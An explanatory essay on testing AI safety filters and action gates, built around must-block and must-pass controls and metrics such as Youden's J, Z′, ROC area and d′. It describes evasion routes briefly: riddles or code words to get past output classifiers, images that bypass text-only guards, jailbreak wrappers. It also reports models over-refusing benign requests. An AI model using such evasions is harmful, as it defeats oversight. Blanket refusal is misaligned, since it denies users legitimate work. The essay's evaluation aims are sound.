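# Positive controls for AI safety filters: how to show that a filter discriminates and does not simply block everything

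## Why a perfect block rate does not show that a filter works

A safety filter checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system and blocks some of it. Companies put such filters around large language models because training alone does not make the models reliably refuse harmful requests. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round that training. The usual evidence for a filter is its block rate, the share of harmful test items that it blocked. But a filter that blocks everything scores 100%, the same as one that recognises harm perfectly.

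Two kinds of filter matter here. A guard classifier is a model that reads a prompt or a response and labels it allowed or blocked, separately from the model that answers. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents one such model, credits Llama Guard (2023) with introducing the approach of having a language model sort prompts and responses by a list of risks. An action gate is a component that approves, stops or escalates an action an AI agent proposes, before the agent carries it out. (An agent, in this sense, is a language model that can run commands, edit files or use other software.)

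### Where the filters sit

The simplest guard classifier checks each prompt before it reaches the model. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup of this kind. If the classifier labels a prompt "unsafe", the system returns a fixed refusal text and the model never receives the prompt. Otherwise, the system passes the prompt to the model unchanged.

A guard can also watch the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one classifier on the prompt and another on the model's output. The output classifier updates its score with each token (a short piece of text), and the system cuts the reply off once the score passes a threshold. Attackers then found ways to make the model answer in riddles or agreed code words, which look harmless to a classifier that sees only the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues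 (2026) therefore used a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt.

A filter can block a prompt without refusing it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers screened each prompt before it reached the model. Flagged prompts were either refused or sent to a weaker model. Both outcomes count as blocks, because the user did not get Fable 5's answer.

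The most widely used action gate with published details is probably the one in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its "auto mode" replaces the older system, in which the user approves each command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check, as do edits inside the user's project. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced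 that it would extend to most Claude apps from late October.

Many filters work in stages, and an evaluator should count the final decision. The first stage of the Claude Code gate is instructed to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. Cunningham and colleagues built a guard on the same plan, in which a first classifier that needs little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. A first-stage flag adds some computing time but does not otherwise affect the user, so from here on "blocked" means blocked by the final decision.

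### Four outcomes and two rates

Before a test begins, someone has to decide whether each item is harmful. That judgement is the item's reference label, and the test then gives each item one of four outcomes.

| | Filter blocks it | Filter passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful item** | correct block | missed harm |
| **Harmless item** | false block | correct pass |

Two rates come out of the table:

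- Detection rate = correct blocks ÷ all harmful items
- False-block rate = false blocks ÷ all harmless items

The detection rate uses only the harmful items in the upper row, and the false-block rate uses only the benign items in the lower row. No detection rate, even a perfect one, limits how high the false-block rate could be. An evaluator who tests only harmful items therefore has no data for the lower row and can't infer the false-block rate from the upper one.

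Three hypothetical filters are tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. Filter A blocks all 200. Filter B blocks 95 of the harmful items and 5 of the harmless ones. Filter C blocks 95% of all items at random.

| Filter | Harmful items blocked | Harmless items blocked | Detection rate minus false-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 points |
| B | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 90 points |
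| C | about 95 of 100 | about 95 of 100 | about 0 points |

On the harmful half of the test alone, A ranks first with a perfect score, and B and C are nearly tied. C's count varies a little by luck, so it would beat B outright in more than four runs out of ten. Yet only B's decisions have anything to do with harm. A gives the same protection as switching off the model. C gives less, because an attacker who sends the same request fourteen times has a better than even chance of getting it through.

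The results on the harmless items show which filter can tell them from harmful ones. The last column, Youden's J, is zero for any filter that blocks harmful and harmless items at the same rate, however strict or lax it is. B may still not be good enough for every use. When the harmful items involve weapons, five misses in a hundred may be far too many, and an operator might sensibly accept more false blocks to reduce them. But adjusting how strict a filter is only makes sense if it can tell harmful items from harmless ones.

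Filter A is the simplest example of a blanket refuser, a filter that blocks everything, or everything on one topic or in one format, whether or not it is harmful. The essay *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* raises the same problem with language models that refuse without a separate filter, and argues that counting refusals "rewards caution without testing judgment."

Published results often have this gap, at least in their headlines. Sharma and colleagues had people attack a prototype of their classifiers for more than 3,000 hours, and no one found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A prototype that refused all of it would have done at least as well against the attacks, so the attack record is evidence of detection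 only when read alongside the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. The paper reports the 44%, calls such rates impractical, and describes a redesigned system that added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built a year later flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

Claude Code's gate, auto mode, has a similar headline figure. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic slipped one dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. All 1,053 commands were dangerous, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% therefore doesn't show whether the gate lets ordinary work through. Anthropic separately reports that auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its own employees' real work.

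### Four ways for a decision to ignore harm

Filters that block nearly everything do get close to publication. Zhang and colleagues compared several defences on Google's Gemini models, and the set-up with the best safety score refused between 74% and 100% of the matched harmless requests. They call it "a near-uniform refuser rather than a working defense". Blocking everything is the easiest fault to find, because almost any harmless item will expose it.

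A handful of harmless items is no longer enough when a filter blocks a whole topic. For example, an evaluator might test a filter that blocks anything to do with biology on 100 requests for help with dangerous pathogens and 100 harmless requests drawn from general use, five of which happen to concern biology. The filter would block all 100 dangerous requests and only five harmless ones. That result beats filter B's, even though the biology filter cannot tell a weapon-maker from a student revising for an exam.

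Fable 5 started out close to this. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and a finer classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A topic ban can be good policy, and this one may well have been, but it isn't evidence that the filter can discriminate within the topic.

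In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that figure alongside roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, and noted that developers had complained about the interruptions. Switching the old filter off for a random 85% of queries would produce the same drop in biology diversions. To rule that out, one needs the detection rate before and after the retraining. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve either medicine or weapons), but gives no figure.

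Low refusal rates on general traffic have the same weakness. Few people ask a chatbot about chemistry on a given day, so a filter could refuse many harmless chemistry questions and barely raise the overall refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false blocks was more noticeable on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole.

**Blocking a whole format.** Attackers often wrap a request in a role-play script or a cipher, and a filter can learn to react to the wrapping. If every wrapped item in a test set is harmful, such a filter will appear to be good at catching jailbreaks. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector that fired on 78% of harmless requests placed inside a jailbreak wrapper. The rate fell to zero after its developers added hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, to the training data.

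The repair is not always so easy. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a compact guard classifier that went through six rounds of new training data and one change of training objective. Repeatedly, a version that caught more disguised harmful requests also blocked more disguised harmless ones, or a version that blocked fewer of the harmless ones also missed more of the harmful ones. This suggests that the classifier's decisions depended partly on the disguise, although the pattern isn't pure format blocking, since the two rates need not be equal. The paper warns that attack-only test sets measure detection but not over-blocking.

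**A filter can give one constant answer because the input never reaches it.** Zhang and colleagues gave 100 plainly worded harmful requests to two guard classifiers that read only text. WildGuard blocked all 100 and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. The researchers then turned the same words into pictures and put a neutral placeholder in the text field, and neither guard blocked any. They also sent 200 harmless requests as pictures, half of them chosen to look suspicious, and the guards blocked none of those either. The answer was the same for all 300 pictures because none of them reached the guards. Without the harmless requests, the result would have looked like poor accuracy with pictures.

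In this experiment the constant answer was "pass". It would be "block" if engineers had set the system to stop whatever the filter fails to process, and a broken connection would then look like perfect safety. Scoring rules can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues counted an empty response as a refusal, to account for filtering by the companies that host the models. Under that rule, a pipeline that had crashed would get a perfect score on harmful prompts. The model behind the filter can also hide the fault. One of the text-only guards blocked nothing, but one model behind it refused 91 of the 100 requests shown as images by itself.

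A laboratory test that feeds commands straight to an action gate's classifier would miss the problem of commands that bypass the classifier in real use. Many Claude Code users write standing rules that approve commands in advance. As of June 2026, by Anthropic's count, about 5% of active command-line users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules with much the same effect. If such rules stayed in force in auto mode, the most dangerous commands would run without reaching the classifier, so auto mode sets the rules aside.

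### Items with known answers

The remedy is to include test items whose correct result nobody disputes. A must-block control is an item that any working filter should block, such as a plain request for instructions to make a nerve agent. If the item gets through, either the filter has failed or the item never reached the filter.

A must-pass control is an item that any working filter should let through, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives this kind of harmless use as an example. A filter that blocks indiscriminately fails the control, provided the item is among the things it blocks.

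The must-block and must-pass controls are both positive controls in the broad sense that each must give a known result if the test works, though writers differ over which one to call by that name. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting the condition on the must-pass control. The question about killing a computer process would expose a filter that blocks everything, and perhaps one that reacts to violent words, but not one that blocks all of biology or everything in cipher. It also wouldn't show whether pictures reach the filter. Any claim that a filter works therefore needs evidence to rule out each of four possibilities: that it blocks everything, blocks a topic, blocks a format, or gives a fixed answer to inputs it never received.

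## Test items with known answers

A laboratory test can also give the same result for every sample. An inactive reagent makes every sample look negative, and a contaminated one makes every sample look positive. Laboratories catch both faults by running a few samples with known results alongside the test samples.

### Controls in the laboratory

Suppose a biochemist is testing twenty plant extracts for an enzyme. The positive control, a tube with a known amount of the purified enzyme, must give a strong reading. The negative control, which contains everything except the enzyme, must give almost no reading. If the positive control stays blank, part of the procedure has failed, and a blank reading from an extract no longer shows that the enzyme is absent. If the negative control gives a strong reading, something other than the enzyme is producing the signal, so a strong reading from an extract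 doesn't show that the enzyme is present. In either case, the biochemist discards the run, finds the fault and starts again.

In a filter test, a block is the signal. A must-block control corresponds to the tube with the purified enzyme, which should produce a signal, and a must-pass control corresponds to the tube without it, which should not. A filter that blocks everything gets the must-block control right and the must-pass control wrong, just as a contaminated reagent produces a signal in both tubes.

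A control only checks the steps it goes through. Purified enzyme in clean water would give a good reading even if plant sap destroyed the enzyme in every real extract, so careful laboratories put their controls in the same kind of material as the samples. Controls for a filter likewise need to resemble the inputs it will handle. *Enmo Safety* (2026), which tests a layer of outside checks on language models, first measured Claude Haiku 4.5 without those checks. The model refused none of the items from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but it refused 77.8% of the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, where the model has to act as an agent. The samples were small, at 25 items per benchmark and three runs each, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Anyone using only the XSTest questions as must-pass controls would have concluded that the model almost never over-refuses.

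Antivirus software has had both kinds of control for decades. The EICAR test file is a harmless string of 68 characters that antivirus makers agreed to detect as if it were a virus. An administrator who saves it to a folder and gets no warning knows that the scanner is off or isn't reading that folder. A warning proves less, because a program that recognised only this string would also give one. Testing laboratories also scan large collections of clean files and publish the false alarms. For many years the magazine *Virus Bulletin* gave its VB100 award only to products that detected every virus in its core collection and raised no false alarms on clean files, so a scanner that flagged everything could not win.

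### Measuring the gap between controls

Many guard classifiers produce a score first and then compare it with a threshold. With scores, an evaluator can measure how far apart the must-block and must-pass controls lie. Drug-discovery laboratories, which may run hundreds of thousands of compounds through one assay, use the Z′-factor for this:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₊ + σ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean scores of the positive and negative controls, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. Each control has a band that extends three standard deviations from its mean towards the other mean, and Z′ is the share of the distance between the means that neither band covers. The bands touch when Z′ is zero and overlap when it is negative. By convention, a Z′ of 0.5 or more is excellent.

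A hypothetical classifier scores prompts from 0 to 1 and blocks at 0.5. Its must-block controls average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its must-pass controls average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.06.

Z′ = 1 − 3(0.05 + 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 1 − 0.33/0.70 ≈ 0.53

A second classifier might average 0.95 on the must-block controls and 0.93 on the must-allow controls, with standard deviations of 0.02. It would block everything, and its Z′ would be 1 − 0.12/0.02 = −5. On the must-block controls alone, it would look better than the first classifier because its scores there are higher and vary less.

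Z′ works badly on yes/no decisions, for which the detection rate and false-block rate are better measures. If a block counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the standard deviation adds no separate information about the filter, because it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the block rate. Filter B from the earlier example, which blocks 95% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones, has a standard deviation of about 0.22 for each group and a Z′ of about −0.45. It would fail the laboratory convention, although it blocks harmful items nineteen times as often as harmless ones. A filter with equal error rates on harmful and harmless items would need to get them down to about 2.6% just to reach a Z′ of zero. For a filter that blocks everything, which is the most important case, Z′ is undefined because both standard deviations and the difference between the means are zero.

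Z′ has two more limitations, even when scores are available. First, it does not depend on the threshold, so the first classifier would keep its 0.53 if an operator set the threshold at 0.01 and blocked everything. Second, it depends on which requests the evaluator picked as controls. In an assay, the controls are usually repeats of one material, so their spread is mostly measurement noise. A filter's controls are different requests, so their spread also depends on the selection. Fifty near-copies of one obvious request would give a small standard deviation and a misleadingly high Z′.

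### Would the attack have worked anyway?

In clinical research, a trial has assay sensitivity if it can distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. This matters most when a trial compares a new drug with an established one and finds no difference. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have, because the patients were getting better anyway or weren't taking their pills. A third group on placebo can settle the question. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect a difference.

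The control for a filter test is the same system with the filter removed. If an attack also fails there, its failure with the filter on is no evidence that the filter works. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), which presents an action gate, reports this comparison for five open models. Attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the gate, depending on the model, and never succeeded with it, so the gate did stop working attacks. It did not do so by blocking every action, since the agents still completed 78% of their tasks and the false-block rate was 0%.

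Test attacks are often weaker than they look. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines detectors of prompt injection, meaning text planted in a document or web page to give an AI system new instructions. On two small models with no defence except the detector, only 41% and 43% of the test injections worked. More than half the items would have done nothing. As it happens, this didn't distort the detection rate much, because the injections that the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught. But nobody could have known that without running the injections. (An injection that fails on one model may also work on another, so a dud isn't necessarily harmless.)

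The comparison in *Enmo Safety* lacked assay sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 already refused every item from three sets of harmful requests without the outside checks. Even good checks could not improve on that, so those items couldn't show whether the checks help.

### What people mean by "positive control"

AI researchers use the term "positive control" in opposite ways. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) uses it for prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu et al., 2026) uses it mostly for actions that must succeed.

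*Doc2Harness* tests how well language models write the software that runs a coding agent. One test checks that the agent can't read files outside its permitted folder. The folder contains a shortcut to an outside file, and the software passes if the file's contents never reach the model. But the contents would also stay away if the reading tool were broken and could not open anything. Ge and colleagues call this a "vacuous pass", and they use three checks to rule it out:

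- The tool must be able to read an ordinary file and deliver its contents. If it can't, the missing contents say nothing about access rules.
- The same shortcut must open through a different tool, which the rule doesn't cover. This shows that there was something to block.
- A shortcut to a file inside the permitted folder must still open. Software that refuses all shortcuts fails here.

If a control fails, its test counts as failed too, even if the test itself passed. Of the 328 tests, 130 have at least one such control. A safety filter needs a control like the check on the inside shortcut, to show that it doesn't block a whole format. Opening the outside file by another route serves the same purpose as running an attack on an undefended model.

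The two usages differ over what counts as the signal. The positive control is an item the filter must block if the signal is a block, or an item it must let through if the signal is something getting through. Weidener and colleagues use "negative control" for a group of prompts that should pass. Both names are defensible, but readers can't interpret "we ran positive controls" until the report states which result was correct.

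| Control | Correct result | What a failure means | What it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must-block item | blocked | the filter misses plain harm, or never received the item | a filter that blocks everything |
| Must-pass item | passed | the filter blocks harmless items of this kind | a filter that passes everything |
| Attack on an undefended model | attack succeeds | the attack is a dud on this model | any fault in the filter itself |

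A control is useful when it would fail if the rival explanation were true. A must-block item tests whether the filter is disconnected, and running the attacks on an undefended model tests whether they were too weak. Only a must-pass item can test whether the filter blocks everything.

*The Same Zero* (2026) compares two sets of defences for an AI agent, both with an attack success rate of zero. The agent completed all 20 harmless scenarios with one set and none with the other. *Lumen-bench* (2026) builds the must-pass control into the score. It pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, such as paying a bribe and paying an authorised invoice, and reports the rate of harmful actions among the pairs in which the model completed the harmless request. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 harmless requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 61, and neither took a harmful action. In the other 49 pairs,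 Haiku may have avoided the harmful action only because it wasn't doing such tasks at all.

### RefusalBench's fifteen prompts

*RefusalBench* has the most fully documented must-block set among these studies. It tests language models on protein-design requests, and for the May 2026 edition Weidener and colleagues ran it on 19 models. Besides its main set of matched prompts, it contains a "should-refuse" module of 15 prompts. Each had to meet five criteria:

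1. It concerns a target that the benchmark's rules already class as high-risk, for example because the organism is on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. It asks the model to optimise a harmful property.
3. It asks for a procedure or something else the user could act on, not just an explanation.
4. It contains no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose.
5. It is specific enough that independent reviewers would agree that refusal is correct.

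More than the other criteria, the fourth distinguishes these prompts from the most dangerous ones in the main set, where every request has a legitimate research context. Weidener and colleagues keep the prompts' wording private and publish only identifiers and digital fingerprints.

The benchmark sent each prompt to each model five times, for 75 trials per model. A well-aligned model was expected to refuse at least 95% of the time. A simple program searched the start of each reply for refusal phrases. It also counted empty replies as refusals, so a model with a broken connection would have scored 75 refusals out of 75. The benchmark tests whole systems, not separate filters, although every refusal by the four Claude models in this module came from a content filter.

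Eight models refused at least 95% of the trials, and seven of them refused all 75. Another eight refused between 9.3% and 89.3%. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one trial (1.3%). For the seven models that refused every trial, the table also shows their refusals of the benign prompts in the main set, which ask for similar design work on ordinary human proteins.

| Model | Should-refuse trials refused | Benign prompts refused |
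|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 75 of 75 | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75 of 75 | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 of 75 | 32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75 of 75 | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75 of 75 | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75 of 75 | 76.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 of 75 | 91.5% |

The middle column is the same for a model that refused almost no benign requests and a model that refused nearly all of them. Weidener and colleagues write that the module confirms that the top eight models refuse because of biological risk and not from "general non-compliance". Their own data contradict this for Kimi K2.6, whose behaviour they describe elsewhere as "near-uniform refusal across all tiers". The module can't support their statement about the other seven either. The statement is probably true for Grok 4.20, but the evidence for it is the 3.0%.

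The should-refuse module is more useful for interpreting the models that refused least. Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek V3.2 refused at most 0.4% of the benign prompts, but they also refused only 1.3% of the should-refuse prompts. They hardly refuse anything in this field, so their low refusal rate on benign prompts is not evidence of precision.

*RefusalBench* also shows how a must-pass control can go wrong. Weidener and colleagues expected well-calibrated models to refuse almost none of the prompts asking for bioinformatics code, at any level of risk. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of them, and the Claude models refused all those involving the most dangerous organisms. Weidener and colleagues consider the possibility that such code could help an attacker about as much as a direct design request, in which case some of the refusals were correct. Prompts whose right answer is this uncertain belong in the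 main test, not among the controls.

### How many controls are enough

A handful of controls will expose a filter that fails all the time. It takes far more to show that a filter rarely fails.

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks a share p of some kind of harmless item. The chance that it lets through all n independent test items of that kind is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same calculation applies to harmful items that the filter fails to block.

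| Controls, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For very small sets, 3/n overstates the bound, so the table gives the exact figures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The 20 harmless scenarios in *The Same Zero* were enough for their purpose, since a system that completes none of 20 almost certainly completes fewer than 15% in general. But an evaluator would need about 750 harmless actions with no blocks to show that a gate's false-block rate is below 0.4%, the rate Anthropic reports for Claude Code's auto mode.

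All of this assumes that the items are independent, and they often aren't. Weidener and colleagues report a 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions near 0% or 100%. For 75 refusals in 75 trials, its lower end is 95.1%, just above their 95% threshold. But the trials used only 15 different prompts, each repeated five times. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently a model responds to it, but very little about how the model would respond to a new one. If each prompt is counted once, the score is 15 of 15, and the lower end of the interval falls to about 80%. The prompts also come from only eight templates. If prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, the uncertainty is greater still.

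Even a perfect score on this module can't show that a model refuses 95% of such requests. That would take about 73 different prompts, nearly the number of trials that Weidener and colleagues ran. This problem doesn't affect the low scores, because one refusal in 75 is far below 95% however one counts the trials.

### BioFirewall's controls

BioFirewall is a rule-based gate for plans that AI agents write for editing human genomes. It allows a plan, flags it for human review or refuses it. In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) took four plans that the gate refuses and disguised them in 46 ways, using cover stories, false approvals and injected commands. None of the disguises turned a refusal into an approval. As a must-block control, the test program first confirmed that the gate refused each undisguised plan. If the gate had not refused one, the program would have marked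 the attacks on that plan as untested.

Must-block items also revealed a fault when language models were tried as an alternative way to screen protein sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed all 482 of the sequences that stood in for toxins. Its 844 replies, which also covered harmless sequences, contained 727 different reasons, many with details of the particular sequence, so a dead connection was not the cause. Since the model gave varied and specific reasons for practically the same verdict every time, a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a filter discriminates.

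Mahaboob Ali and colleagues point out, in discussing the 46 disguised plans, that "a screen that refuses everything has a zero flip rate". They therefore tested plans and genes that the gate should not refuse.

One set has five examples of legitimate research, and BioFirewall refused none of them. Zero refusals in five is compatible with a refusal rate of up to 45%. More seriously, the correct verdict on these five was "flag", not "allow", so a gate that flagged every plan would also have refused none of them. Since a flagged plan has to wait for a person, such a gate would in effect refuse every plan from an agent working alone.

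One test set contained 605 genes with no known hazard, for which the correct verdict was "allow". BioFirewall flagged 6.8% of them, about 41 genes (95% interval roughly 5% to 9%), so it does not simply flag everything. This figure may understate its false-positive rate, because the selection left out genes listed in BioFirewall's own cancer-gene source and genes sensitive to changes in dosage, which it would be most likely to flag.

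Harmless controls also guided the design of a part of BioFirewall that looks for forbidden plans split across several innocent-looking steps. One version of its detector for split-up DNA raised false alarms on 21.7% of harmless sessions. The released version raised none in 60, which by the rule above still allows a rate as high as about 5%. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues then generated new sessions from 20 different random starting points. In 12 of those runs the detector raised one false alarm in 60 sessions, for an overall rate of about 1%. The first result of zero was therefore partly luck, which repeating the same 60 sessions could not have shown.

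The largest claim rests on 288 legitimate research plans, none of which BioFirewall refused. If the plans were independent, the upper bound on the refusal rate would be 1.03%. But 280 of them are the same plan with a different gene name, and all 288 come from three templates. Counting templates instead of plans gives zero refusals in three and an upper bound of 63.2%. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues publish both figures and claim no guarantee for real use. They write that a general bound would need a separately assembled and properly sampled set of plans, not more variants of the same templates.

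## Measuring discrimination separately from readiness to block

Controls can expose a filter that blocks everything, but most filters are less extreme. They differ both in how well they distinguish harmful items from harmless ones and in how readily they block. Lowering the blocking threshold, or adding "when in doubt, refuse" to a prompt, will usually raise the detection rate even if the filter recognises harm no better than before. Medicine and the psychology of perception have long had measures that separate the two.

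### Youden's J

The simplest measure is the one that separated filter B from filters A and C: the detection rate minus the false-block rate. Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, proposed it for medicine, where the search for a perfect test tends to produce several imperfect ones and doctors need an objective way to rate them. With H for the detection rate and F for the false-block rate,

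J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = H + (1 − F) − 1 = H − F

J is zero whenever the two rates are equal, as they are for a filter that blocks everything, passes everything or blocks at random. In a real test, the random filter's J will be slightly above or below zero by chance, while J for the other two will be exactly zero. A negative J means that the filter blocks harmless items more often than harmful ones, and swapped labels are the first thing to check for.

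J gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false blocks. This implies a ratio between how bad a missed harmful request is and how bad a false block is. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* is about this ratio. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, one point on the false-block rate affects 999 times as many requests as one point on the detection rate. The threshold with the highest J is then best only if a missed harmful request is 999 times as bad as a false block. J is therefore better suited to showing that a filter discriminates than to deciding how strict it should be.

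### The ROC curve and the area under it

A filter that produces a score has a different pair of rates at each threshold. With the threshold above every score, the filter blocks nothing, so H and F are both 0. As the threshold falls, each additional harmful item blocked raises H and each additional harmless item blocked raises F. Once the threshold is below every score, the filter blocks everything, and both rates are 1. Plotting these pairs with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

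A filter that blocks at random falls on the diagonal from (0, 0), where it passes everything, to (1, 1), where it blocks everything. Weisstein explains in *Youden's J Statistic* that J at each threshold is the height of the ROC curve above this diagonal.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) showed that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. For a filter, an area of 1 means that every harmful item scores higher than every harmless item, and an area of 0.5 means that the scores separate the two no better than chance.

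An operator deploys a classifier at one threshold, but the area under the curve, like the Z′-factor, doesn't depend on that threshold. A classifier can have an area of almost exactly 1 and still block everything because its threshold is too low.

Something similar happens when a company updates a model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models and set each threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts. They then updated the language model without changing the classifier or threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-block rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the area barely moved, from 0.917 to 0.911. The detection rate rose from 40% to 79%, so an evaluator who tested only harmful prompts would have recorded a large improvement. In another comparison,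 detection fell from 74% to 37%, while the area changed by less than 0.005.

A detector can also have a high area under the ROC curve and still catch almost no attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal state. For one family of attacks, a detector had an area of 0.942 on Llama 2 and 0.918 on Llama 3. At a threshold meant to block 5% of real users' harmless prompts, it caught 11.4% of those attacks on Llama 2 and 0.2% on Llama 3. On Llama 2, the attack scores were bunched just under the threshold, so raising the false-block rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have raised detection to 100%.

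The choice of harmless prompts used to set the threshold also matters. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the same detector's threshold on a curated collection of instructions, again aiming to block 5%, the detector blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model.

With some guards, an operator can't reduce false blocks by adjusting the threshold without losing nearly all the protection. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes one such guard, which reasons in words before giving its verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were practically 0 or 1, and at a false-block rate of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its detection.

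An evaluator should therefore report the operating point (H and F at the threshold in use), measured on traffic similar to what the filter will handle. The area is also useful because it shows whether a better threshold might exist.

### Choosing the threshold on the test set

An evaluator who tries every threshold on the test items and reports the best result will overstate the filter's performance. For example, a filter that scores items at random has a true J of zero at every threshold. But in a test with 50 harmful and 50 harmless items, some threshold will by chance have more harmful than harmless items above it, and the best J will average about 0.12. With 500 of each, the average is still about 0.04.

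Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this bias with real data in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They treated the pooled records of 44,503 people who had filled in a depression questionnaire as the whole population. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies from it at each of four sample sizes and picked the cut-off with the highest J in each study.

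| Participants in each study | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points |

Specificity stayed within one point of the true value, probably because only about one person in ten had major depression. A study of 100 people therefore estimated sensitivity from about ten cases and specificity from about ninety. Many filter tests have the opposite imbalance, with hundreds of attacks and a few dozen harmless prompts, so their measured false-block rate is likely to be lower than the true rate.

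*GuardNet* (2026), which presents a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, reports that sweeping the threshold raised the detector's F1 score (a common measure of accuracy, explained below) from 0.77 to 0.92. The paper warns against tuning the threshold on the final test set, because the resulting estimate is too optimistic. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) avoids this problem. It presents a gate that executes an action, asks the user or refuses. The gate's developers chose a threshold of 0.65 on held-out training data, using a rule fixed beforehand, and then ran the gate once on each test set.

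### d′ and c

J changes when the threshold moves, so a higher J doesn't necessarily mean better discrimination. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, has two measures that separate discrimination from the choice of threshold by modelling the scores behind the decisions.

Assume that the scores of harmless items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume that the scores of harmful items follow a normal distribution of the same width, with its mean further up, at d′ (read "d prime"). The filter blocks anything above a threshold t. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) = 1.645. Then:

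- the false-block rate is the share of harmless scores above t, which gives z(F) = −t
- the detection rate is the share of harmful scores above t, which gives z(H) = d′ − t

Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The second measure, the criterion c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two means, t − d′/2. In terms of the two rates,

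c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c is zero, the filter misses harmful items as often as it blocks harmless ones. The filter leans toward blocking when c is negative and toward allowing when c is positive.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.645 | −1.645 | 3.29 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Second filter | 0.99 | 0.90 | 2.326 | 1.282 | 1.04 | −1.80 | 0.09 |

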